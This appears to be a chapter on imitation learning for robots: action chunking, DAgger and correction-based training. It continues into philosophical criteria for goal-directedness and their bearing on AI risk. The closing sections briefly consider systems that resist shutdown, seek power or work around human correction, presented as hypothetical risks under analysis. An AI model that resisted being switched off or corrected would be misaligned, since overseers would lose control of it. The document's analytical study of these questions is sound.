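### Acting on old observations

Lazzati and colleagues question whether chunking works because of the chunks themselves. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Delayed policies did better than chunks on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, but worse on Robomimic, a set of tasks that includes Tool Hang. The table gives success rates in percent for the best chunk length or delay.

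| Task | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues give three reasons for the benefits of chunking. The first is that human behavior depends on more than the present state. For example, people opening a drawer often paused after reaching the handle. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current observation can't determine when to start pulling. An observation from before the pause contains that information. But tasks with more of this behavior did not benefit much more from chunking, so there had to be other causes.

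Acting on older observations also reduces compounding error. The clone has made fewer mistakes earlier in a run, so an older observation is more like the training data. In a worst-case analysis, error can grow by a factor on the order of 2^T over T steps for a policy that uses the present state. A k-step chunk and a k-step delay both reduce this factor to (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, it falls from about 10^30 to about 3 × 10^10, though neither number is a realistic forecast for a robot.

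The third reason is "implicit ensembling". A network trained to predict chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, much like a group of models that each use different evidence. Picking the delay at random at every step uses all of these learned relationships between observations and actions instead of the single one that a fixed delay uses, which closed most of the gap on Tool Hang. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays did as well as chunking or better.

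These results come from robots that receive 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60 commands a second, delayed policies could not match chunking, perhaps because people do not update their movements that fast. Other researchers are studying how much of its own history a policy can use as input. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues that methods for balancing long and short chunks do not explain why policies that take new observations more often fail.

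Less drift does not imply more outcome-seeking. Chunked and delayed policies succeed more often while responding less to the present state. If someone bumps the arm, a chunked policy continues with its planned actions, and a delayed policy acts for several steps on the scene as it was before the bump. A low-level controller may still pull the arm back to its planned positions, which would look like recovery. The real-robot experiment also compared different ways of running a single trained network. Its success rate changed, even though whatever it had learned about the purpose of the task stayed the same.

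### Do errors shrink in practice?

The theory of chunking assumes that errors fade at a steady rate everywhere. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks by adding a small error to one action, replaying the remaining actions unchanged for 24 steps, and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. The gap between the two runs clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states tested on any task. It clearly grew in 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task, and in the rest the change was too small or uncertain to classify. Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which the gap tended to level off.

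When the policy took a new observation at every step, the gap often stopped clearly growing but rarely shrank. Measuring the gap could miss a robot that finished the task by another route. Even so, the result suggests that chunking can succeed where its theoretical assumption does not hold, and that frequent observation alone does not make a clone correct its errors. The single-task policies had learned from expert demonstrations with no added disturbances. Goyal concludes that a policy needs explicit training on disturbed states and the actions that correct them.

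## DAgger and other ways of teaching corrections

Noise injection collects corrections by pushing the expert off course. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the clone goes off course by itself, and the expert then says what to do in each state the clone reached. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger in 2011, and many later methods for training robots on corrections build on it.

### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

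1. The expert performs the task, and a first clone trains on the recordings, as in ordinary behavior cloning.
2. The current clone performs the task while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action it would take in each of those states.
4. These labeled states join the data from all earlier rounds.
5. A new clone trains on the whole collection, and the next round begins at step 2.

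The expert's answers in step 3 are used only as training labels and don't steer the clone. If the clone is heading for a wall and the expert answers "turn left", that answer goes into the dataset, but the clone still hits the wall. After the final round, the algorithm returns the clone that did best in validation, which may not be the last one.

In an optional version of DAgger, the expert takes control at each step of the clone's run with probability β, which shrinks each round. Early clones can be so poor that they spend most of a run in states a better clone would never visit, and the expert's occasional actions get them out.

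The loss function is the same as in behavior cloning, so training still measures only agreement with the expert, but now in states the clones reached.

### Two rounds in the corridor

Suppose the corridor from the earlier example is ten cells long. Its only gap is on the south side of the fifth cell and opens onto a large room. The demonstrations go straight to the door, so the first dataset contains ten cells, all labeled "east". The first clone steps east everywhere, except that it occasionally steps south at the gap.

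In round one, the clone slips through the gap during a 20-step run. It continues east along the row below the corridor until it hits the wall, then pushes against the wall for the rest of the run. The expert labels the cell below the gap "north" and the five cells east of it "west". Ten of the 20 labels are for the cell where the clone got stuck.

In that row, the "west" labels outnumber the single "north" label 14 to 1. Suppose the retrained clone therefore goes west everywhere in the row. When it slips in round two, it walks west from the gap until it meets the opposite wall. The expert again labels the cell below the gap "north" and labels the four cells west of it "east". A clone that fits all the data now walks toward the gap from either side and steps back into the corridor.

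If the second round's data had replaced the first round's, the clone would have no examples from the cells east of the gap and might get stuck there again. Keeping all the data prevents this kind of forgetting.

The clone has no labels from the rest of the room because it never went there. If its first version had followed the east rule perfectly, it would have stayed in the corridor and learned nothing new from DAgger.

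### The no-regret argument

The proof that DAgger works treats training as a repeated game. In round i, the learner commits to a policy π̂ᵢ. The round's loss, ℓᵢ(π), is then the average disagreement between a policy π and the expert in the states that π̂ᵢ reaches. The learner's loss, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ), is therefore its error rate in the states its own actions lead to. This error rate is the ε′ in the bound uTε′.

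Let ε_N be the average loss of the single policy that does best on all N rounds together. The learner's average regret is the gap between its own average loss and this benchmark:

regret = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(π̂₁) + … + ℓ_N(π̂_N)] − ε_N

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as N grows. DAgger picks the policy that best fits all past rounds, which is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl around a single best setting of the policy's parameters. By round i, the newest data make up only 1/i of the total, so the best setting moves by an amount on the order of 1/i. Over N rounds, these movements add up to an amount on the order of log N, so their average shrinks to zero as N grows.

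At least one policy in the sequence must do no worse than the average, so its error in its own states is at most ε_N plus the regret. Substituting this for ε′ gives

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The bound holds once the number of rounds is on the order of uT, ignoring logarithms. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε_N = 0.001, the middle term is 0.2 and the proof needs a few hundred rounds. That assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the basic version of the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds, or 40,000 in this case, though Ross and colleagues got good results with 20.

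The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which a deep network does not have. It also requires an expert who can label any state the clone reaches. The expert must be able to recover from the clone's mistakes, or u will be large. ε_N also has to be small, so some policy available to the learner must match the expert in all the states that the successive clones visited. More rounds cannot make up for a network that is too simple, or for an expert whose decisions depend on information the learner lacks.

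DAgger's guarantee looks less impressive beside the newer results for cloning with the logarithmic loss. The known bound for DAgger is u times cloning's when the expert is deterministic and the assumptions that make cloning's shortfall grow only linearly with T hold. Foster and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the policy class, no method of querying the expert during training can improve on cloning in the worst case. They still think querying the expert probably helps in practice, for reasons that standard theory is too coarse to capture.

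### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space and has no barriers. A person steered with a joystick while the kart moved at a fixed speed. The clone was a linear formula that computed a steering angle five times a second from the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled images.

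Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. An earlier interactive method, which chooses randomly among the policies it has trained, still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's clone almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. Training and testing both used the same track, so the clone could have learned corrections that work only there.

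The second test used randomly generated stages of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of each button press. The clone received only features of the screen and its own recent actions. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labeled states, and the score was the average distance Mario traveled in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

Ordinary cloning again stopped improving as data accumulated. Its Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from farther away and never showed how to escape from right beside one. DAgger's clones got stuck in the same places, received labels there and learned to get out. The best version, in which β halved every round, traveled 3,030 units on average. The version with no expert control after the first round averaged 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that this second version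 collected too many copies of the same stuck position, as in the corridor example.

DAgger helped less in a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that ignored the previous letter identified 82% of characters correctly. Adding the correct previous letter as an input during training raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which used the program's own guesses during training, raised it to 85.5%. In this task, a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so mistakes are less likely to compound.

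### Changing what the expert provides

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell changed this in AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate). The clone runs until a randomly chosen step and tries an action, then the expert takes over and finishes the task. The label is the total cost from that step onward, so driving off a cliff gets a much higher cost than a small steering error that the expert easily fixes. The constant u disappears from the bound because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake.

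This information takes a lot of work to collect. A 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe the measured outcome of only one action, and the expert has to perform the rest of the task to produce it. Because AggreVaTe's labels depend on these outcomes, a policy trained on them learns from outcomes as well as from the expert's choices.

People find it hard to label actions without controlling the machine. A driver turning a disconnected steering wheel, for example, can't feel whether a correction is working. In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019), a person watches the clone and takes over when it gets into trouble. Only the person's actions go into the dataset. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses this approach for a clothes-folding robot. The operator steps in when the robot enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, then guides it back to a valid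 stage of the fold.

Human gating removes the need to label every step, but the data depend on the operator's judgment. If the operator lets a small error pass, the clone gets no correction for it. The no-regret proof does not directly apply, because it assumes the expert labels the states of the whole run.

Other variants let a program decide when to involve the expert:

- **SafeDAgger** (Zhang and Cho, 2016) trains a second network to predict when the clone's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. The expert takes over in those states, and only those states join the dataset.
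- **EnsembleDAgger** (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. The clone keeps control only if the networks agree with one another and their average action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires the expert's action at every step, so this method makes training safer but doesn't save labels.
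- **ThriftyDAgger** (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) requests help when a state is unfamiliar or when the clone seems unlikely to finish the task from there. It adjusts its thresholds to stay within a budget for the person's time. It estimates the chance of finishing from past successes and failures, so outcomes influence when the expert helps, though the labels are still the expert's actions.

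A clone can be confidently wrong, in which case a method based on unfamiliarity alone won't request help.

### Manufactured corrections

Sometimes a formula can replace the expert. Pomerleau shifted and rotated ALVINN's camera images, and for each altered image he computed a new steering direction that would bring the van back to the point on the road the person had been driving toward.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA used a similar method in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Their cars carried three cameras, one in the center and one on each side. An image from the left camera shows roughly what the center camera would see if the car were too far to the left. They simulated other positions by distorting the images, and labeled each one with the steering that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds. In a typical road test, the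 car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads.

These methods yield as many corrections as the designers want without anyone having to drive badly. But they work only when someone can calculate both the view from a displaced position and the right response. This is feasible for a car slightly out of position on a flat road, but much harder for a robot that has dropped a shirt. The designers also chose the two-second return, so a car that comes smoothly back to its lane is doing what the formula specified.

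### Robots trained on human takeovers

Most recent work on corrections concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA for a robot arm and hand on human takeovers, using the corrective segments more often than other data. Success rates were on average 25% higher than with standard fine-tuning on previously collected data. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a related approach that reserves a set share of each training batch for the newest corrections, so that a few new examples aren't lost among many old ones.

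Corrections can be poor. A person has difficulty taking over a humanoid robot's whole body and hands at once, and *ROVE* (2026) warns that policies can copy the operator's hesitation and mistakes. ROVE uses reinforcement learning to extract a better policy from corrections of mixed quality. These problems are smaller when the expert is a program. *DreamVLA* (2026) starts its expert from states in the learner's failed runs and keeps only the recoveries that succeed.

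*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the operator does after taking over. In ordinary human-gated training, the operator usually continues the task from wherever the robot got stuck. In RaC, the operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current stage of the task and ends the run. The method uses no reward and trains with the usual imitation loss.

Backing up is often easier than fixing a problem on the spot. For example, a robot can start putting a shirt on a hanger from many positions, but the shirt is on the hanger correctly in very few. Backing up also lets the robot try again. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, the robot has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

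Hu and colleagues found that such behavior is rare in standard data. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, the robot returned to an earlier position in only 3.68% of the runs. In their own simulated assembly task, operators who were not told to back up spent three to ten times as long pushing forward as backing up.

After training on five hours of data, the RaC robot hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Another laboratory had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. With only 60 trials, the difference in success rates could easily be chance, and the laboratories used different robots and setups. Hu and colleagues' comparison within their own laboratory is better evidence. On the same shirt-hanging task, RaC needed at most half as much data to perform as well as training on ordinary demonstrations, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger.

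The success rate also rose with the average number of times the robot backed up in its successful runs. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. However, the trend was across successive rounds of training, and policies from later rounds had more data of every kind, so it doesn't show that backing up more often would help a given policy.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) argue in *π\*0.6* that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over from the robot disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and a person can't easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Their company, Physical Intelligence, which trains robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, therefore combines corrections with reinforcement learning. A second network estimates how many steps remain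 until success. The method labels each of the robot's actions as good or bad according to whether it improved on that estimate, but always labels human corrections as good.

On the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Because the full method uses both corrections and rewards, a robot that recovers from a mistake after training could have learned to do so from either.

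### When the expert is a language model

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the usual version, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, which is behavior cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher provides its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) develops a general form of the method and connects it to DAgger, with the student's partial answers as the states and the teacher's probabilities as the labels.

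The teacher can label text with less effort than people can. It can process a finished 1,000-token answer in a single pass and provide 1,000 labels, each covering every possible next token. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teachers' text. The model initially scored 55.0% on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised its score to 74.4% using 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% using 17,920 hours.

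The teacher still has to respond well to the student's mistakes. If the student makes an arithmetic error and the teacher's most likely continuation keeps the wrong number, the student learns to keep it too. The noisy expert in Sriraman and colleagues' experiment is an extreme example of an unreliable teacher, because it never recovered after its first error.

### When interaction adds little

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) compared DAgger with ordinary cloning on a simulated clinic. About 100 patients call one at a time, and the policy must assign each one to one of four doctors or turn the patient away. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a good policy keeps some appointments free. The experts were optimization programs, and both methods trained on 4,000 simulated sessions.

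DAgger reduced costs by 8.5% when the expert knew in advance which patients would call, but by only 0.9% when the expert planned for a single predicted future and 0.1% to 0.5% when it planned for several. Gawas and colleagues explain that an expert with perfect foresight visits a narrow set of situations, so the learner's own runs add useful variety. The other experts face the same uncertainty as the learner, and their demonstrations already cover most of what it will encounter.

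Choosing a better expert helped more than adding interaction. DAgger with the all-knowing expert took 13.5 hours to train and produced a policy with an average cost of 1,957. Ordinary cloning of an expert that considered five possible futures took 3.8 hours and lowered the average cost to 1,758.

### Recovery without a reward

Learning to recover doesn't require a reward signal. In DAgger, the labels don't depend on whether the task succeeded, yet Mario learned to escape from obstacles and the kart learned to stay on the track. A RaC robot backs up and tries the hanger again because its operators taught it to, although it may look determined to hang the shirt.

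The corrections do contain information about the goal, because the expert was pursuing one. After two rounds of DAgger in the corridor, the east rule no longer fits the data. The door rule does, but so do a memorized list of what to do in each labeled cell and a rule to return to the corridor and then go east. If something pushes the agent two cells south of the corridor, it lands in a row with no labels. The memorized list doesn't cover that row, but either of the two rules would bring the agent back.

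The kind of rule a network learns may depend on the number and variety of corrections it gets. The Mario clones trained on up to 100,000 labeled states and did better than ordinary clones on randomly generated stages, so what they learned was not limited to particular locations. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a VLA on only five to eight human corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. This raised its success by 40% when the robot started from the states where the corrections had been made, but there was no such benefit when the objects were in new positions or the kitchen was new.

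Bahety and colleagues also used the corrections in a different way, by having the operator describe the purpose of each one in words, such as keeping a mug clear of the coffee machine. A vision-language model turned the descriptions and recordings into a formula that scored object positions. When the formula detected a familiar problem, the system predicted the results of several possible action chunks and executed the one with the best score. On a coffee-mug task with new object positions, this method succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% for fine-tuning on at least as many. In another test, a rule learned from a single correction prevented a collision in all ten new kitchens. The method didn't change the underlying VLA, so the improvement came from the operator's stated purpose and an explicit comparison of predicted results, neither of which is part of copying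 the corrections.

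## Why recovery is taken as evidence of a goal

Anything that keeps recovering from setbacks can look determined to reach a result. In the 1940s, engineers and philosophers began turning this impression into a criterion for purpose. They hoped to explain how animals and machines can have goals without assuming that all of them have conscious minds or that future events cause present ones.

### Steering by the remaining error

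Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to wartime research by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who were trying to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then classified behavior by its inputs and outputs alone. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behavior as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event.

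Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purposeful behavior is vague, and clarify it with examples. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving toward any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is moving toward one, and its remaining distance to the target controls what it does next. This is negative feedback, and they reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by such feedback.

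Some purposeful acts don't use feedback once they begin. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes probably can't reach its muscles in time to alter the movement. If the frog jumps aside, the snake misses, but we wouldn't conclude that it wasn't trying to catch the frog. Similarly, a robot executing an action chunk generally can't respond to new observations until the chunk ends.

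Feedback can also make errors larger. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and overshoot again, in wider and wider swings. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The movement drifts off course even though the patient wants to drink the whole time.

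### The same end by different routes

Philosophers developed the criterion further. R. B. Braithwaite contributed the concept of plasticity in *Teleological Explanation* (1947), and Gerd Sommerhoff looked for one account that would cover people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel defined a system as plastic if it can reach its goal by alternative paths or from different starting points, and as persistent if, within limits, it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal.

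The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the water content returns to that level.

*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) defends a strong form of the criterion, in which having a goal simply means having a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. For example, a hungry rat finds the food at the center of a maze from any entrance, takes another passage if someone blocks one, and climbs over any hurdles.

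In the corridor example, pushing the agent through the gap tests persistence, and closing the gap behind it tests plasticity. Both properties concern how the agent would respond to many different disturbances, so one successful return is only a single data point.

### Flint's version

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* brought a similar criterion into AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin is in effect a new starting point, so the definition merges persistence (recovering from perturbations) with plasticity (reaching the target from different starting points).

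A building crew, together with its site and materials, is an optimizing system because if someone removes a few walls at night, the crew puts them back and the house still gets built. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit instead of returning to the old one. A capped bottle of water isn't one either. The cap keeps the water in, but water that is already outside has no tendency to return.

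One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program can still arrive at 1.414. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. If the new value is −1, the program as printed settles on −1.414, and if it is 100, the guesses grow without limit. Two or three successful recoveries would not have revealed these failures.

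Flint proposes three measures of an optimizing system:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of perturbation the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily, and a growing tree does not.
- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different spot in its valley.

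Flint deliberately leaves intentions out of the definition of an optimizing system. A tree qualifies because it regrows after someone cuts it down, but Flint doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent, so by this standard recovery alone cannot establish agency.

### A ball in a bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there after a nudge, unless a push sends it over the rim or a ridge on the slope stops it. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal, yet it seems to be both plastic and persistent.

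Flint accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system and treats the difference as one of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system handle far more disturbances. For example, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

Kodaj denies that the marble is persistent at all, because barriers inside the bowl would leave it stuck, while a rat would find a way around them. But whether something counts as persistent then depends on which obstacle is chosen. A fast marble can roll over a low ridge, and a high enough wall will stop any rat. Kodaj's argument therefore supports Flint's idea of a scale better than it supports a sharp line.

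Nagel tried to make the distinction by also requiring that the connection between disturbances and corrections come from the way the system is organized, and not from laws of nature alone. A steam engine's governor, for example, has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce its steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. Bedau answers that smashing the bowl also removes the connection between the marble's displacement and its return, so the marble passes Nagel's test too. Requiring more than one restoring force also fails. A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has two, gravity and magnetism, but no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

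After rejecting six such conditions, Bedau concludes that the missing condition is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, whereas the marble's return need not be good for anything. If the same marble and bowl were part of an animal's organ of balance, they would belong to a goal-directed system, although their physics would be unchanged. Kodaj objects that a person could set out to count the blades of grass in a garden for no reason, and the counting would have a goal but no particular value. If Bedau is right, however, an agent's movements alone are not enough to establish whether it has a goal.

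### A thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor is too cold and off when the sensor is warm enough. If someone opens a window, it brings the room back to temperature as long as the heater is powerful enough. But it can only switch the heating on and off, so it can't close the window, or light a fire when the heater breaks. It also responds only to its sensor, so a candle next to the sensor will keep the heating off while the rest of the room gets cold.

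Many defenders of the feedback criterion count thermostats as goal-directed. The John Templeton Foundation, a philanthropic organization, lists them among goal-directed systems, along with homing torpedoes and hurricanes. A thermostat is also easy to retarget, since a small turn of its dial changes its target temperature.

Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* suggests why many people remain unconvinced. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly. Bennett expects that if one simple mechanism turned out to link the fly's position to the tongue's movement, thoughtful people would take this as evidence that the explanation in terms of wants was wrong.

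Even a detour can come from a simple rule. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) describes how Portia spiders hunt. They appear to scan the terrain and then take a roundabout path that puts their prey out of sight. Experimenters found that the spiders choose each direction by whether horizontal lines are in view, although they seem to plan ahead. In their usual surroundings, this rule produces the most direct route to the prey.

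The low-level controller that pulls a robot arm back into position after a bump works much like a thermostat.

### A table with every answer

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses an example by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs play tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible continuations and chooses the move that leads to the best result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. Suppose the table contains exactly the moves the search would choose. If someone moves a piece in the middle of the game, both programs respond with the same correct move. The table recovers from every disturbance of the board, yet Shah finds it intuitively less goal-directed than the search.

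Changing the rules can distinguish the search program from the table. If three in a row now loses the game, the search program can adjust to the new rule at once, while the table still gives moves suited to making rows.

Someone who judges purpose only by behavior can accept that the table has a goal as long as the rules stay the same. Okasha prefers to look inside the system, because behavior alone leaves many possibilities for what the goal is, if the system has one. On this view, the best candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common is an internal representation of the goal that helps produce the behavior.

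A more practical reply is that nobody could build such a table for most real tasks. A black-and-white image with just 100 pixels has about 10^30 possible versions, so a policy that acts on camera images can't have stored an answer for each one. When it acts well in a state unlike any in its training data, it must be generalizing. This makes recovery from unfamiliar states better evidence of a goal than recovery from states covered by recorded corrections. The policy could still be using a rule like the spider's, though, and there may be no clear line between following such rules and pursuing a goal. Shah describes a continuous spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition.

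### Changing the outcome instead of the route

Psychologists who study animal learning use a stricter concept of goal-directed behavior. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it wants the food, or just because the lever is there. Okasha describes two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson for telling these cases apart.

To apply the first, an experimenter makes the food less desirable, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then gives the rat access to the lever again. The test is normally run without delivering any food, so the rat can't learn from receiving the less desirable food after a press. The pressing is a habit if the rat presses as much as before, but if it presses less, its behavior depends on the food's current value.

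The other criterion is that the animal must be able to learn a new link between action and outcome when the experimenter arranges for the food to follow a different action. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha and others consider the second criterion too demanding, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new causal relationships.

A recovery test changes the agent's situation but leaves the outcome's location and value unchanged. Dickinson's tests change the outcome's value or how to get it. Adding two more agents to the corridor shows the difference. One has a table listing the right step from each cell to the original door. The other follows the door rule but first checks whether reaching the door is still worthwhile.

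| Change | East rule | Complete table | Door rule | Door rule with a value check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A push off the path | Drifts | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| The door moves to another wall | Goes east | Goes to the old place | Goes to the new place | Goes to the new place |
| The door is no longer worth reaching | Goes east | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Does something else |

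The push separates only the east rule from the others. Moving the door separates the table from the door rule, provided the door rule gets the door's new location. The last change separates an agent with a fixed goal from one that can revise its goal.

The devaluation test is hard to apply to a clone. Illness can make food less valuable to a rat, but a clone trained only to copy may have no input or internal state through which an outcome could lose value. A clone that fails the test might therefore have a fixed goal or no goal. Moving the outcome is a more natural test.

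Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also require a purposeful agent to do more than compensate for disturbances. They hold that it must start an action in relation to a goal and end it in a way that makes sense, by registering success, persisting or giving up coherently. Suppose someone puts the shirt on the hanger while the robot is still reaching for it. If the robot carries on with the motions of hanging the shirt, it has failed to register that the task is done, even if it copes well with being bumped.

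Giving up can be reasonable too. Okasha points out that people often abandon a goal or switch to another when an attempt fails. An agent that leaves the path after a push may be lost, but in principle it may have changed its goal.

### Does copying a goal-seeker require a goal?

In a 2019 essay on whether people will build goal-directed AI, Shah offered imitation learning as a way to create an agent that isn't goal-directed. Such an agent would act in the world, but only by copying another agent's behavior. The researcher Wei Dai objected that if the person being copied has a goal, an imitator that can predict what this person would do in a novel situation seemingly has to perform the same sort of computation as a goal-directed agent. Dai added that an imitator that can't cope with novel situations seems more like a tool than an agent.

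Shah replied that people are not fully goal-directed, so an imitation of a person need not be either. Shah thinks this alone shows that agents can be less than fully goal-directed.

Shah also suggested that a goal a system adopts from someone else may not count as its own. Suppose an assistant pursues X because its user does, then switches to Y when the user does. It seems directed at whatever the user wants, rather than at X. Shah expects such an assistant to lack some of the "convergent instrumental subgoals", intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal.

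This argument assumes that the assistant keeps learning from its user. Shah agreed that a network trained while the user pursued X would probably keep pursuing X if it learned nothing further. Ordinary clones also stop learning after training, so the argument about borrowed goals gives little reassurance about them.

In another answer, Shah said that an imitator unsure about a new kind of resource could check what the person would want before taking it, if its designers had given it a way to ask. Shah added that imitation learning as practiced at the time would extrapolate somehow, so the system might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it.

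Dai's argument applies to an imitator that generalizes as the person would, and Shah doubts that ordinary imitation learning produces one. Recovery tests bear on this disagreement because they put the clone in situations where it has no demonstrations to copy. A clone that drifts isn't generalizing as the person would, so Dai's argument doesn't apply to it. Recovery makes Dai's conclusion more plausible, but an agent can do what a planner would do without planning, as the spider does. If the clone keeps recovering as the disturbances become more varied, its behavior gets harder to explain by a simple rule.

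### Two readings for AI risk

Many concerns about advanced AI involve systems that pursue an unintended outcome and work around obstacles, including human attempts to correct them. If clones drift after a disturbance, that suggests copying people does not by itself give a system goals of its own. A clone that can't return to a corridor is unlikely to get around a determined human supervisor. It may still cause harm, but the harm would be more like an accident than the pursuit of an aim.

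The other reading starts from what developers want. A policy that errs on average once in 1,000 steps and never recovers will finish a 10,000-step task without an error in about one run in 22,000. Developers who need long tasks done reliably will therefore prefer systems that recover, and will train them with corrections or rewards. Shah, responding to Flint's essay, pointed out that as AI systems become robust to more kinds of perturbation, they could also become robust to attempts to turn them off.

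These readings are compatible, since the first describes what copying alone produces and the second describes what developers are likely to add. The second is more or less worrying depending on how the added recovery works. If thousands of recorded corrections are enough to make a robot reliable, it could still recover from errors without seeking particular outcomes. But if a system has to work out what leads to the desired result to be reliable in varied conditions, developers will produce outcome-seeking systems even if they don't intend to.

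### Finishing a task and seeking power

Recovery within a task is very different from power-seeking, the behavior that causes most concern. A robot can put a shirt back on its hanger without having any goal about future shirts and without resisting being switched off. To seek power, it would also have to recognize that resources or continued operation would help it, and act on this when nobody had shown it how.

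Flint's concept of robustness explains why the ability to recover from one kind of disturbance doesn't imply the ability to recover from another. A self-driving car may cope well when something moves it to a different part of the road, yet fail completely when someone changes a few bits of its code. The square-root program corrects any reasonable change to its current guess but can't recover if someone closes the window it runs in. We therefore need separate evidence for each kind of disturbance.

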